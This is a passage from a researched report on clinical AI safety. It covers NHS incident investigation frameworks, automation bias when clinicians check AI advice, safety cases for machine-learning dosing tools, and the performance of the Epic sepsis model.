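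Expertise may partly explain why the specialists more often found faulty software and the local teams more often found problems with how people used it, since some of the local teams had no IT professional. But the incidents also differed. Staff usually reported problems to the specialist office through IT support, which would attract technical faults, while many of the delayed diagnoses began with a clinician who had too many messages to read. Powell and colleagues also counted badly designed screens as a problem of use. To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the incidents, both kinds of team would have to investigate the same cases.

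### England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework

The NHS in England has moved away from RCA. Its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) replaced the Serious Incident Framework and is now compulsory for hospital, ambulance, mental health and community services. Its four principles are to involve the people affected with compassion, use systems-based methods, respond in proportion to what can be learned, and make oversight supportive and focused on improvement.

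The third principle gives organisations more choice. They may carry out a full investigation, look for themes across many incidents, or hold an *after action review*, a structured discussion in which the people involved compare what they expected with what happened. A trust can then spend its time on a few thorough investigations instead of many superficial ones.

England's national investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), assessed progress in October 2025. Its *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* reports that staff welcomed the move away from blame but often lacked the skill to use the new methods. Many could talk about systems and fill in the diagrams, but listed factors without explaining how they had interacted. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed it. For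 most, this was their only training in systems-based investigation, and few had an experienced colleague to guide them.

Resources varied widely between trusts. Some employed dedicated investigators, while at others staff attended training in their own time. Investigators who were short of time still relied on written statements, although the framework recommends interviews. Statements are a poor way to learn what someone believed and why, because the investigator cannot ask follow-up questions.

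These findings come from interviews with HSSIB's own investigators and teachers, who meet hundreds of NHS staff but may mostly hear from those who need help. The findings describe how people investigate, not whether patients are safer. A separate study, funded by England's national health research institute, is examining the framework's effects. NHS England replied that it was revising its training standards and would review the toolkit with HSSIB's help.

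Mental health services have found the methods especially hard to apply. After a suicide, investigators may never learn why the person acted when they did. RCA has the same difficulty, and *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of research on community mental health, reports criticism that RCA oversimplifies the causes of suicide. HSSIB (2026) has published the second of three model investigations in mental health care for others to learn from.

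Flexibility also has a drawback, because many incidents that once led to an investigation now lead to an after action review. If the cortisol case had happened in England, a trust might reasonably have chosen a review, since the patient recovered. The clinicians could have explained that the result looked normal, but they could not have known about the other unflagged tests. To find those, someone would have had to bring in the laboratory and run the script.

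A trust may also overlook a case. The law firm Bevan Brittan's *Patient safety incidence response framework PSIRF implementation to impact* quotes a coroner in East London who found that poor governance had prevented a trust from recognising a case as worth investigating. The coroner feared more people could die as a result.

### Protected evidence and answers for families

HSSIB investigates risks across the NHS and does not assign blame or liability. It became an independent statutory body in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. The Act lets it require people to give evidence, but generally forbids it to disclose what they say or any other material it holds for an investigation. This protection is often called a "safe space". HSSIB may release material to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Otherwise, someone who wants the material, such as a coroner, generally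 has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the likely damage to future investigations. The protection does not cover hospitals' own investigations.

The argument for protecting what staff tell investigators from disclosure is that a nurse may say as little as possible if she expects her words to reach a regulator or a court. Staff in many studies describe this fear, and air accident investigators have long had similar safeguards. HSSIB can already compel people to answer, so protection is supposed to make their answers more candid. Candour is hard to measure, and no study has compared protected and unprotected interviews about the same healthcare incidents.

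Families may object that the people who know most about a death can tell an investigator in private what they never have to tell the family. When Parliament was considering the law, the health service ombudsman, who investigates patients' complaints, argued that secrecy would make it harder for families to get justice. HSSIB publishes its reports, and families can still obtain the patient's records from the hospital, complain, sue or take part in an inquest. Even then, families who learn why the system failed may not find out what a particular doctor did.

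Splitting the work between bodies can meet both needs if each does its part. HSSIB can find out why a hazard exists while the hospital gives the family a full account and a regulator considers any misconduct. This fails the family if the hospital points to HSSIB's investigation and says little itself. In *Mental health inpatient settings*, HSSIB asked the government to clarify what restorative learning after deaths should involve, including high-quality and transparent investigations.

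HSSIB's future is uncertain. A government-commissioned review in 2025 recommended moving its work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can take action against them. Staff may speak less freely to investigators who belong to the same organisation as the inspectors, even if the law separates the two. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced legislation on HSSIB's future. HSSIB was still publishing investigations in November 2026, according to its *News, events and blog*.

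An investigation's independence and protected evidence do not guarantee that anyone acts on its findings. In November 2025 HSSIB reported that electronic record systems were still contributing to missed and delayed care, despite earlier national recommendations. A thorough national investigation can achieve as little as a weak local one if nobody has both the duty and the money to make the changes.

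### Investigating an incident that involves AI

The methods that uncovered the cortisol problem required someone to see what the clinicians had seen. This is harder with AI, because the supplier may have changed the software since the incident and the same input may not produce the same output twice.

AI scribes listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that she has stopped taking a blood thinner, but the final note lists it as a current drug. The note alone doesn't show how the error arose, but an investigator who also has the recording, the transcript, the draft and the doctor's edits can find the step at which the information changed.

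| Where the error first appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The transcript | The software misheard the patient |
| The draft note | The software transcribed her correctly but summarised her wrongly |
| The final note | The doctor or a colleague introduced the error while editing |

In the first two cases, the doctor also missed the mistake. A weak RCA might stop there and remind doctors to read their notes. An investigator using CAST would ask how many notes the doctor had to check that day, how often the drafts contained errors, and whether anyone had told the doctor what to look for.

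The investigator would need several things that a hospital may not keep:

- **The original input and output.** A supplier or hospital may delete recordings to protect privacy, which would leave nothing to compare with the note.
- **The exact version of the software.** This includes the model, its settings and any instructions that the hospital or supplier added.
- **Logs of what the clinician saw and did.** If logs last only 30 days, like those for the VA's alerts, the evidence could disappear before anyone notices the harm.
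- **A safe copy to test.** The investigator could repeat the case many times and change one detail at a time, as Ren and Liao did with a sepsis model.
- **The supplier's records.** One hospital may see a single strange error, while the supplier may have heard of 20 like it.

HSSIB can legally demand evidence, but a hospital's own investigators may have only the evidence the contract entitles them to. Before it buys the system, a hospital should therefore agree on access to evidence, its storage, and notice of software updates. If the contract lacks these terms, whoever approved the purchase is partly responsible for a failed investigation.

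Investigators are also unlikely to hear about an incident if the software fails without any visible sign, as a broken alert does. In October 2026 HSSIB warned that a function in the NHS's electronic referral service could remove patients from hospital worklists with no notification to anyone. If an AI tool leaves a symptom out of a note, the omission may be just as hard to notice. As with the unflagged tests, somebody has to look for such errors, for example by regularly comparing a sample of notes with the recordings.

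HSSIB is now investigating AI scribes in acute hospitals. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that hospitals are adopting scribes faster than anyone is learning about the risks, and that ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents are still immature. The investigators will use an analysis framework designed for AI systems. They will examine how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and who people locally and nationally think is accountable for the technology's safety. They expect to report in summer 2027. Until then, hospitals that use scribes could at least keep the recordings and drafts long enough for someone to investigate.

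## Can clinicians check the AI advice they are responsible for?

A hospital that makes clinicians answer for every decision made with AI is relying on them to notice when the software is wrong. The rule protects patients and is reasonably fair if clinicians usually do notice. Otherwise, patients get little protection and the clinician becomes a liability sink, blamed for errors they were unlikely to catch. Most experiments use written cases or simulated patients, so they are better evidence of how clinicians respond to bad advice than of how often it harms patients.

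### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a clinician to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem that the software did not flag. One cause is trust built on past accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

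Real products are wrong much less often, and no patient depended on the answers, so these figures do not estimate the effect in a clinic. They do matter for blame, because if very experienced radiologists are wrong more than half the time when the software's advice is wrong, a colleague who makes the same mistake would often pass Reason's substitution test.

Clinicians also need independent information to check the advice against. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software has marked, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to repeat much of the diagnostic work. Accepting the suggestion is far quicker, so clinicians under time pressure may accept it even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones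 but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Sánchez describes a study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had missed. They detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors.

In another experiment in the review, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers said it came from an AI or from a human expert.

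### Trials with wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

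*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations with doctors whose recommendations contained errors in half of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Because only half of the cases contained errors, the loss in those cases may have been about twice as large. Some doctors did not see the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

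*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied mistakes that an AI made without tampering. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. In some consultations, an AI assistant suggested diagnoses during the conversation. The doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

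When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference could be due to chance. Hard cases mislead people as well as software, so an investigator should not assume that a doctor who agreed with a wrong suggestion was following it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason to want the study repeated independently.

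### Explanations, training and reminders of responsibility

Explanations have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI. Neither a diagnosis with little or no explanation nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses made a clear difference.

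However, the model itself was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly that way, compared with 75% when it gave a plain answer and 65% for the first item on its list. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better advice rather than better checking. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a less encouraging study from 2023, in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points without explanations and about nine with them.

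Training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan. It may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Hospitals might also hope that clinicians will check more carefully if they know they will be held responsible for the result. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, with 96 doctors recruited through a Chinese online platform. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answers.

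| What the doctors were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific (control group) | 59.2% |
| They bore full responsibility | 59.6% |
| They shared it equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders appeared when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

With only 24 doctors in each group, the low score for shared responsibility could be due to chance. The cases came from a medical licensing exam, on which GPT-5.2 probably gives few wrong answers, so the reminders may have helped doctors accept good advice more than catch bad advice. Still, simply telling doctors they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy.

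### Clinicians with AI and AI alone

Adding a clinician to an AI system does not always make it more accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

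*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, tested a more structured method in which 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system assessed cases independently, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did. The AI scored 90% alone, but its lead over the two collaborative groups was small enough to be due to chance. The trial supports asking for independent opinions but provides no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI.

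Clinicians can lower accuracy by rejecting good AI advice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a JAMA article, says that clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. The problem may grow as models improve. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

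The results depend on the task and the tool. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, an AI working alone wrote much worse reports on nerve and muscle tests than neurologists did, and the neurologists' reports did not improve when they were given the AI. In a 2026 study reported by Dermatology Times, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience outperformed three AI systems on 1,117 skin lesion cases.

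A high score by AI alone on written cases is not enough reason to remove the doctor, because in those cases someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. But a doctor's ability to examine patients and find out what they want is not evidence that the doctor can catch the AI's diagnostic mistakes.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Whether review improves accuracy depends on how often the reviewer catches wrong recommendations and how often they override correct ones. Suppose software makes 200 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 6 of the 10, which leaves 4 errors, but also wrongly overrides 5% of the 190 correct recommendations, which adds 9.5. The total rises from 10 errors to 13.5, even though the reviewer caught most of the software's mistakes.

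Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce by overriding correct recommendations. If *e* is the software's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, the reviewer must override less than a fraction *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) of the correct recommendations. In the example, the limit is 6 out of 190, or 3.2%. The table gives the limit for other values of *e* and *c*.

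| Software's error rate | Reviewer catches 40% | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

The limits are strict for accurate software because most of its recommendations are correct, which leaves a reviewer few errors to catch and many chances to override a correct recommendation. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error improves accuracy only by wrongly overriding fewer than 5.3% of the correct recommendations.

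Real reviewers can exceed that. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examines diagnosis in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. It reports that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would add about 30 errors. But override rates vary between tasks, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

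The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but some are more harmful than others. A reviewer who stops a fatal overdose does more good than harm, even if they also cause several unnecessary blood tests. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if the errors the reviewer caught were, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as those they introduced.

Telling clinicians to be more sceptical may not help, because they are then likely to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. To catch more errors without making new ones, they need better information about which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

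### How clinicians learn to ignore alerts

Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts may stop reading any of them. In *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, the 2026 presentation of MIT's VA study, Thomas, Kim and colleagues report about 10 million alerts in 30 days and give two figures for the override rate, 85.1% and 92%. A handful of rules accounted for much of the 85.1%, and several of those rules concerned business processes rather than patient care.

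The researchers say that people perform measurably worse when more than about 10% of alerts are false or need no action. Once the share of such alerts passes roughly 10% to 30%, having alerts is often worse than having none. The researchers then count every alert that clinicians at the VA overrode as false or needing no action, which goes too far because some of those alerts were presumably useful.

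Missing feedback keeps the problem going. When an alert's only button is "OK", clicking it leaves no record of whether the alert was useful, so no one learns that the rule triggering it needs fixing. The alert keeps appearing, and the clinician gets used to clicking without reading. When an important warning arrives in the same kind of box, the clinician may dismiss it out of habit. An investigator could call that carelessness, but the clinician formed the habit by dismissing thousands of alerts from the hospital's own software.

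Thomas and colleagues recommend replacing the "OK" button with a choice such as "Accept" or "Ignore", and asking clinicians who ignore an alert to say why. The rule's owner could then use those reasons to correct or remove it. Asking for a reason every time would add to clinicians' workload, so a hospital might start with the few rules that produce most of the overrides.

Clinicians also need to know when the lack of an alert is not evidence of safety. In one scenario in the analysis, the software compares each new drug with those the patient already takes, but not with other drugs in the same order. A doctor who ordered two drugs that are dangerous together would see no warning and, if they relied on the alerts, could reasonably take that as a sign that the combination was safe.

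### An automated pump in intensive care

Sujan, White and colleagues interviewed four patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators in 2019 for *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022). They asked about an imagined infusion pump that would use AI to adjust a patient's insulin in intensive care. People in every group thought such technology could reduce mistakes, particularly when staff were tired or distracted.

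Staff also worried that their colleagues would trust the pump too much and lose the skills they would need if it failed. One nurse expected automation to save her only seconds, because she adjusted pumps while assessing the patient. It could also take away one of her reasons to be at the bedside, where she might notice something the pump could not measure. Automating a task may therefore remove some of the information staff need to check the automation.

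The patients were generally positive about AI but wanted human contact. One expected the machines to do a good job but would still feel lost without a person nearby.

Participants thought the pump's electronic logs would make incidents easier to investigate, but some expected clinicians to be held responsible by default. Another nurse imagined explaining a death to a coroner: "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" Her question is still a fair one for any hospital that asks nurses to supervise a machine, although the interviews predate today's AI systems and involved only one hospital's patients and staff.

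### Whether clinicians lose their skills

A clinician who rarely works without AI may become less able to tell when it is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Wachter told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals may get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI.

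The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes could explain the fall. For example, the doctors may have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer to find in the others.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

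| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The results don't rule out a small loss of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish figures suggest looks unlikely among these doctors. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the evidence about them is weaker.

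Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable concern but not an established result. Neither study covers the ability to recognise when AI advice is wrong, which is the skill that matters most for oversight.

### Oversight that is designed to work

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that many of these experiments gave clinicians AI advice without further support. A hospital can instead decide which cases need review, who should review them, and what information the reviewers will have.

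Selective referral sends a reviewer only the cases most likely to need review. Suppose the software in the earlier example gave each recommendation a confidence score, and the 40 with the lowest scores included 8 of the 10 errors. The same reviewer would catch 60% of the 8, or 4.8, and wrongly override 5% of the 32 correct ones, or 1.6. That would leave 6.8 errors in total, compared with 13.5 when the reviewer checked everything. The reviewer would also have five times as long for each case. The result depends on how well low confidence scores identify the software's errors.

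The strongest evidence for this approach comes from live care, in the Swedish MASAI trial. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk.

Sánchez reports a breast screening trial in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. They also had 44% less reading work. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come from raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast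 cancer, and radiologists elsewhere may find it harder to check other kinds of advice.

Another option is to have a second system warn the clinician about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

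The simple warning produced a useful gain, but the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, which may have made them easier for other models to spot. If several models make the same mistake on their own, the light could be green even though the advice is wrong.

Clinicians also need time to check the advice. Doctors in the Spanish simulation took 10.7% longer when they used the assistant. In a clinic of 30 ten-minute appointments, that would add about half an hour to the day. None of the trials above tested how many more errors clinicians catch when they have longer to check, although checking time is one of the few things a hospital manager can directly change.

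### Measuring catches and overrides in live care

Researchers could randomly assign clinics to different forms of oversight, such as reviewing every recommendation or only the doubtful ones, and keep some clinics without AI for comparison. In a sample of cases, clinicians would record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Independent specialists would later determine the right decision, without knowing whether the clinician or the AI had recommended it. The researchers could then measure how often clinicians caught errors, how often they overrode correct advice, and whether patients did better.

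The study would have to be large because errors are uncommon. To measure a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need around 92 wrong recommendations. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, they would have to examine about 1,850 recommendations, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, about 9,200.

To speed this up, they could add fictitious patients with wrong AI suggestions to a radiologist's list, then remove them before anyone acted on the results. Giving real patients wrong advice would be unethical. Regular sessions without AI would show whether skills were declining.

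If clinicians with enough time and information caught most dangerous errors in the AI's advice and rarely overrode good advice, it would be reasonable to hold them responsible for the errors they missed. If they caught few even under those conditions, the hospital would need a different safeguard, and disciplining a clinician for missing an error would mean punishing them for something most of their colleagues would also have missed.

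## Can the safety of clinical AI be shown before and during use?

If clinicians cannot catch most of an AI's errors, more of the responsibility for safety falls on its developers and the hospital that chose to use it. They then need to show patients, staff and inspectors that they have met that responsibility. Engineers in several hazardous industries do this with a safety case, the structured argument that the York researchers add their responsibility diagrams to.

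### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts. The *claim* is the statement that the writers want to establish, and the *evidence* is the test results, records and analyses that support it. The *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The *context* is the conditions under which the claim holds, such as the type of patient and the software version. Engineers usually break a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test.

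Suppose a hospital wants to use software that recommends doses of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure in sepsis. A sudden increase in the dose could cause bleeding or a stroke, and a sudden decrease could leave the organs without enough blood. The AI Clinician's design makes such jumps possible, as noted earlier. A short safety case for this hazard could look like this.

| Part | Sepsis dosing tool |
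|---|---|
| Claim | The tool is very unlikely to cause a harmful sudden change in vasopressor dose |
| Context | Adults with sepsis in one intensive care unit, one version of the software, and a doctor who approves every change |
| Argument | The software rarely recommends a sudden change, a separate limit blocks most of those it does recommend, and the doctor can refuse the rest |
| Evidence | Tests on past patients' records, deliberate attempts to get past the limit, and simulations with the unit's own doctors |

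Writing the argument down makes its gaps easier to find. The limit compares each new dose with the previous one, so it will use the wrong figure if a nurse has adjusted the pump and the record is out of date. It could also delay treatment for a patient who starts bleeding and immediately needs a much larger dose. The doctor is only a partial safeguard, since doctors in the intensive care simulation missed 17% of unsafe recommendations even without time pressure.

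Showing that sudden changes are rare takes a lot of data. If a tool makes *n* independent recommendations without a sudden change, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive recommendations without one. At one recommendation every four hours, that is 500 days of patient care, and more in practice because successive recommendations for the same patient tend to be similar.

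In this case, the developer and the hospital must each supply part of the evidence. The developer can test the software and the limit, but only the hospital can show that its doctors see the previous dose and have time to check it.

### York's method for machine learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build the part of a safety case that covers machine learning. Developers first need a hazard analysis of the whole system, which they could produce with a method such as STPA. They then work through six stages, which for the dosing tool might go as follows.

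1. **Scope.** They decide which safety requirements the software has to meet and which fall to the limit or the doctor.
2. **Requirements.** They turn "avoid sudden changes" into something measurable, such as a maximum change per hour.
3. **Data.** They check that the training records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and record why they chose that design.
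5. **Verification.** They test it on cases it has not seen, including unusual ones.
6. **Deployment.** They connect it to the hospital's systems and test it under realistic conditions.

Each stage produces its own piece of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The second stage affects how much the developers rely on clinicians. For a cancer-screening tool, Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting the required detection and false-alarm rates partly according to how much checking follows. If the developers accept a less accurate model because a radiologist will review its results, the safety case needs evidence that radiologists catch its errors.

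AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and it was designed mainly for software that learns from labelled examples before anyone uses it. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning instead. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, but demonstrates it on a delivery vehicle rather than in a hospital.

In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) considered how to apply AMLAS to healthcare, where regulators had written their rules for software that follows fixed instructions. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* followed in 2023. It warns that a high overall accuracy score can hide poor performance on rare conditions, and it tells developers to involve clinicians throughout. Developers and hospitals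 should also agree on who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it.

### Testing the AI Clinician against four hazards

Festor and colleagues applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician in 2022. With expert clinicians, they defined four scenarios in which a patient would probably receive far too much or too little treatment. They then counted how often doctors had taken the hazardous action in 984,269 data points from past intensive care records.

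| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | Data points with this condition | How often doctors took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

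The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than doctors in three of the scenarios. The difference in the third row of the table could have been due to chance.

The original software had earned points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost points if the patient died. The researchers then retrained it with an added penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision. Across all four scenarios, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original software recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. The retrained version's estimated benefit to patients remained far above that of the doctors' decisions, although such estimates from past records are unreliable.

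These results do not show that the tool was safer than doctors. Nearly three-quarters of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions came from the first scenario, in which they left very low blood pressure untreated. They did this more often when patients were otherwise fairly well, so some doctors may have been right to wait. The researchers tried to exclude dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but some remained in the records. They counted hazardous decisions in the same records they had used for training, and did not study what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions.

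The penalty also made hazardous recommendations only slightly rarer. A developer who needed a stronger guarantee could add a separate limit to block them. The study covered four scenarios and left out others, such as a sudden change in dose or giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure. Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". It provides evidence for part of a safety case, but a complete case would also need tests in a working hospital.

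### How a safety case goes out of date

Evidence applies to the patients, staff and software involved in the tests, and all three can change. A hospital might open a transplant unit and start treating patients unlike any in the training data, a mismatch known as *data drift*. New guidelines might recommend that staff start vasopressors earlier, or the supplier might update the software. A safety case written at launch can become wrong after such changes.

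A *dynamic* safety case links each important assumption to something the hospital keeps measuring. If a measurement crosses an agreed limit, someone has to review the case. For the dosing tool, the safety case might include the following.

| Assumption | What to monitor | When to review the case |
|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the tests | Their ages, diagnoses and blood results | Many more patients fall outside the tested range |
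| Doctors refuse dangerous doses | How often they override the tool, and why | They start accepting almost everything |
| The limit works | How many recommendations it blocks | The number rises sharply or falls to zero |
| The software is the version tested | The version number and local settings | Either one changes |

A fall to zero could mean that the limit has failed without any visible sign, as a broken alert can.

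*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, describes methods in which monitoring triggers the collection of new evidence and a new safety evaluation. One programme it covers, ACR Assess-AI, monitors imaging AI across many healthcare facilities.

Frequent updates make monitoring harder. A unit with ten sepsis patients at a time would need about 50 days to collect 3,000 recommendations from the dosing tool. If the supplier updated the software every month, the unit would never collect enough on one version. The supplier would therefore have to test each update on stored records before releasing it.

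Good care can also make a tool look worse. If a warning prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the warning will count as a false alarm. A hospital could reduce this problem by running the software on a few wards without showing staff its warnings, and comparing the results. The hospital also needs to decide in advance who has the authority to switch the tool off.

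### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of poor performance discovered after launch is a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic records. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine reported its performance in nearly 40,000 hospital stays. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's fact sheet listed this figure as 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model also missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

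The model counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, which may have been part of the problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a prediction based on that order gives the doctor little new information. A later study of 77,000 patients, which Michigan Engineering (2024) describes, also suggested that the model's predictions reflected clinicians' suspicions.

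The sepsis model's accuracy varied widely between studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. Hospitals needed to know how accurate the model would be for their own patients, which they could not learn from a percentage on a fact sheet.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92% on the same measure and outperformed the first at every site.

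The new version still needs local checks. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because they developed within an hour, before a blood count was available. It also did not test whether the model saved lives.

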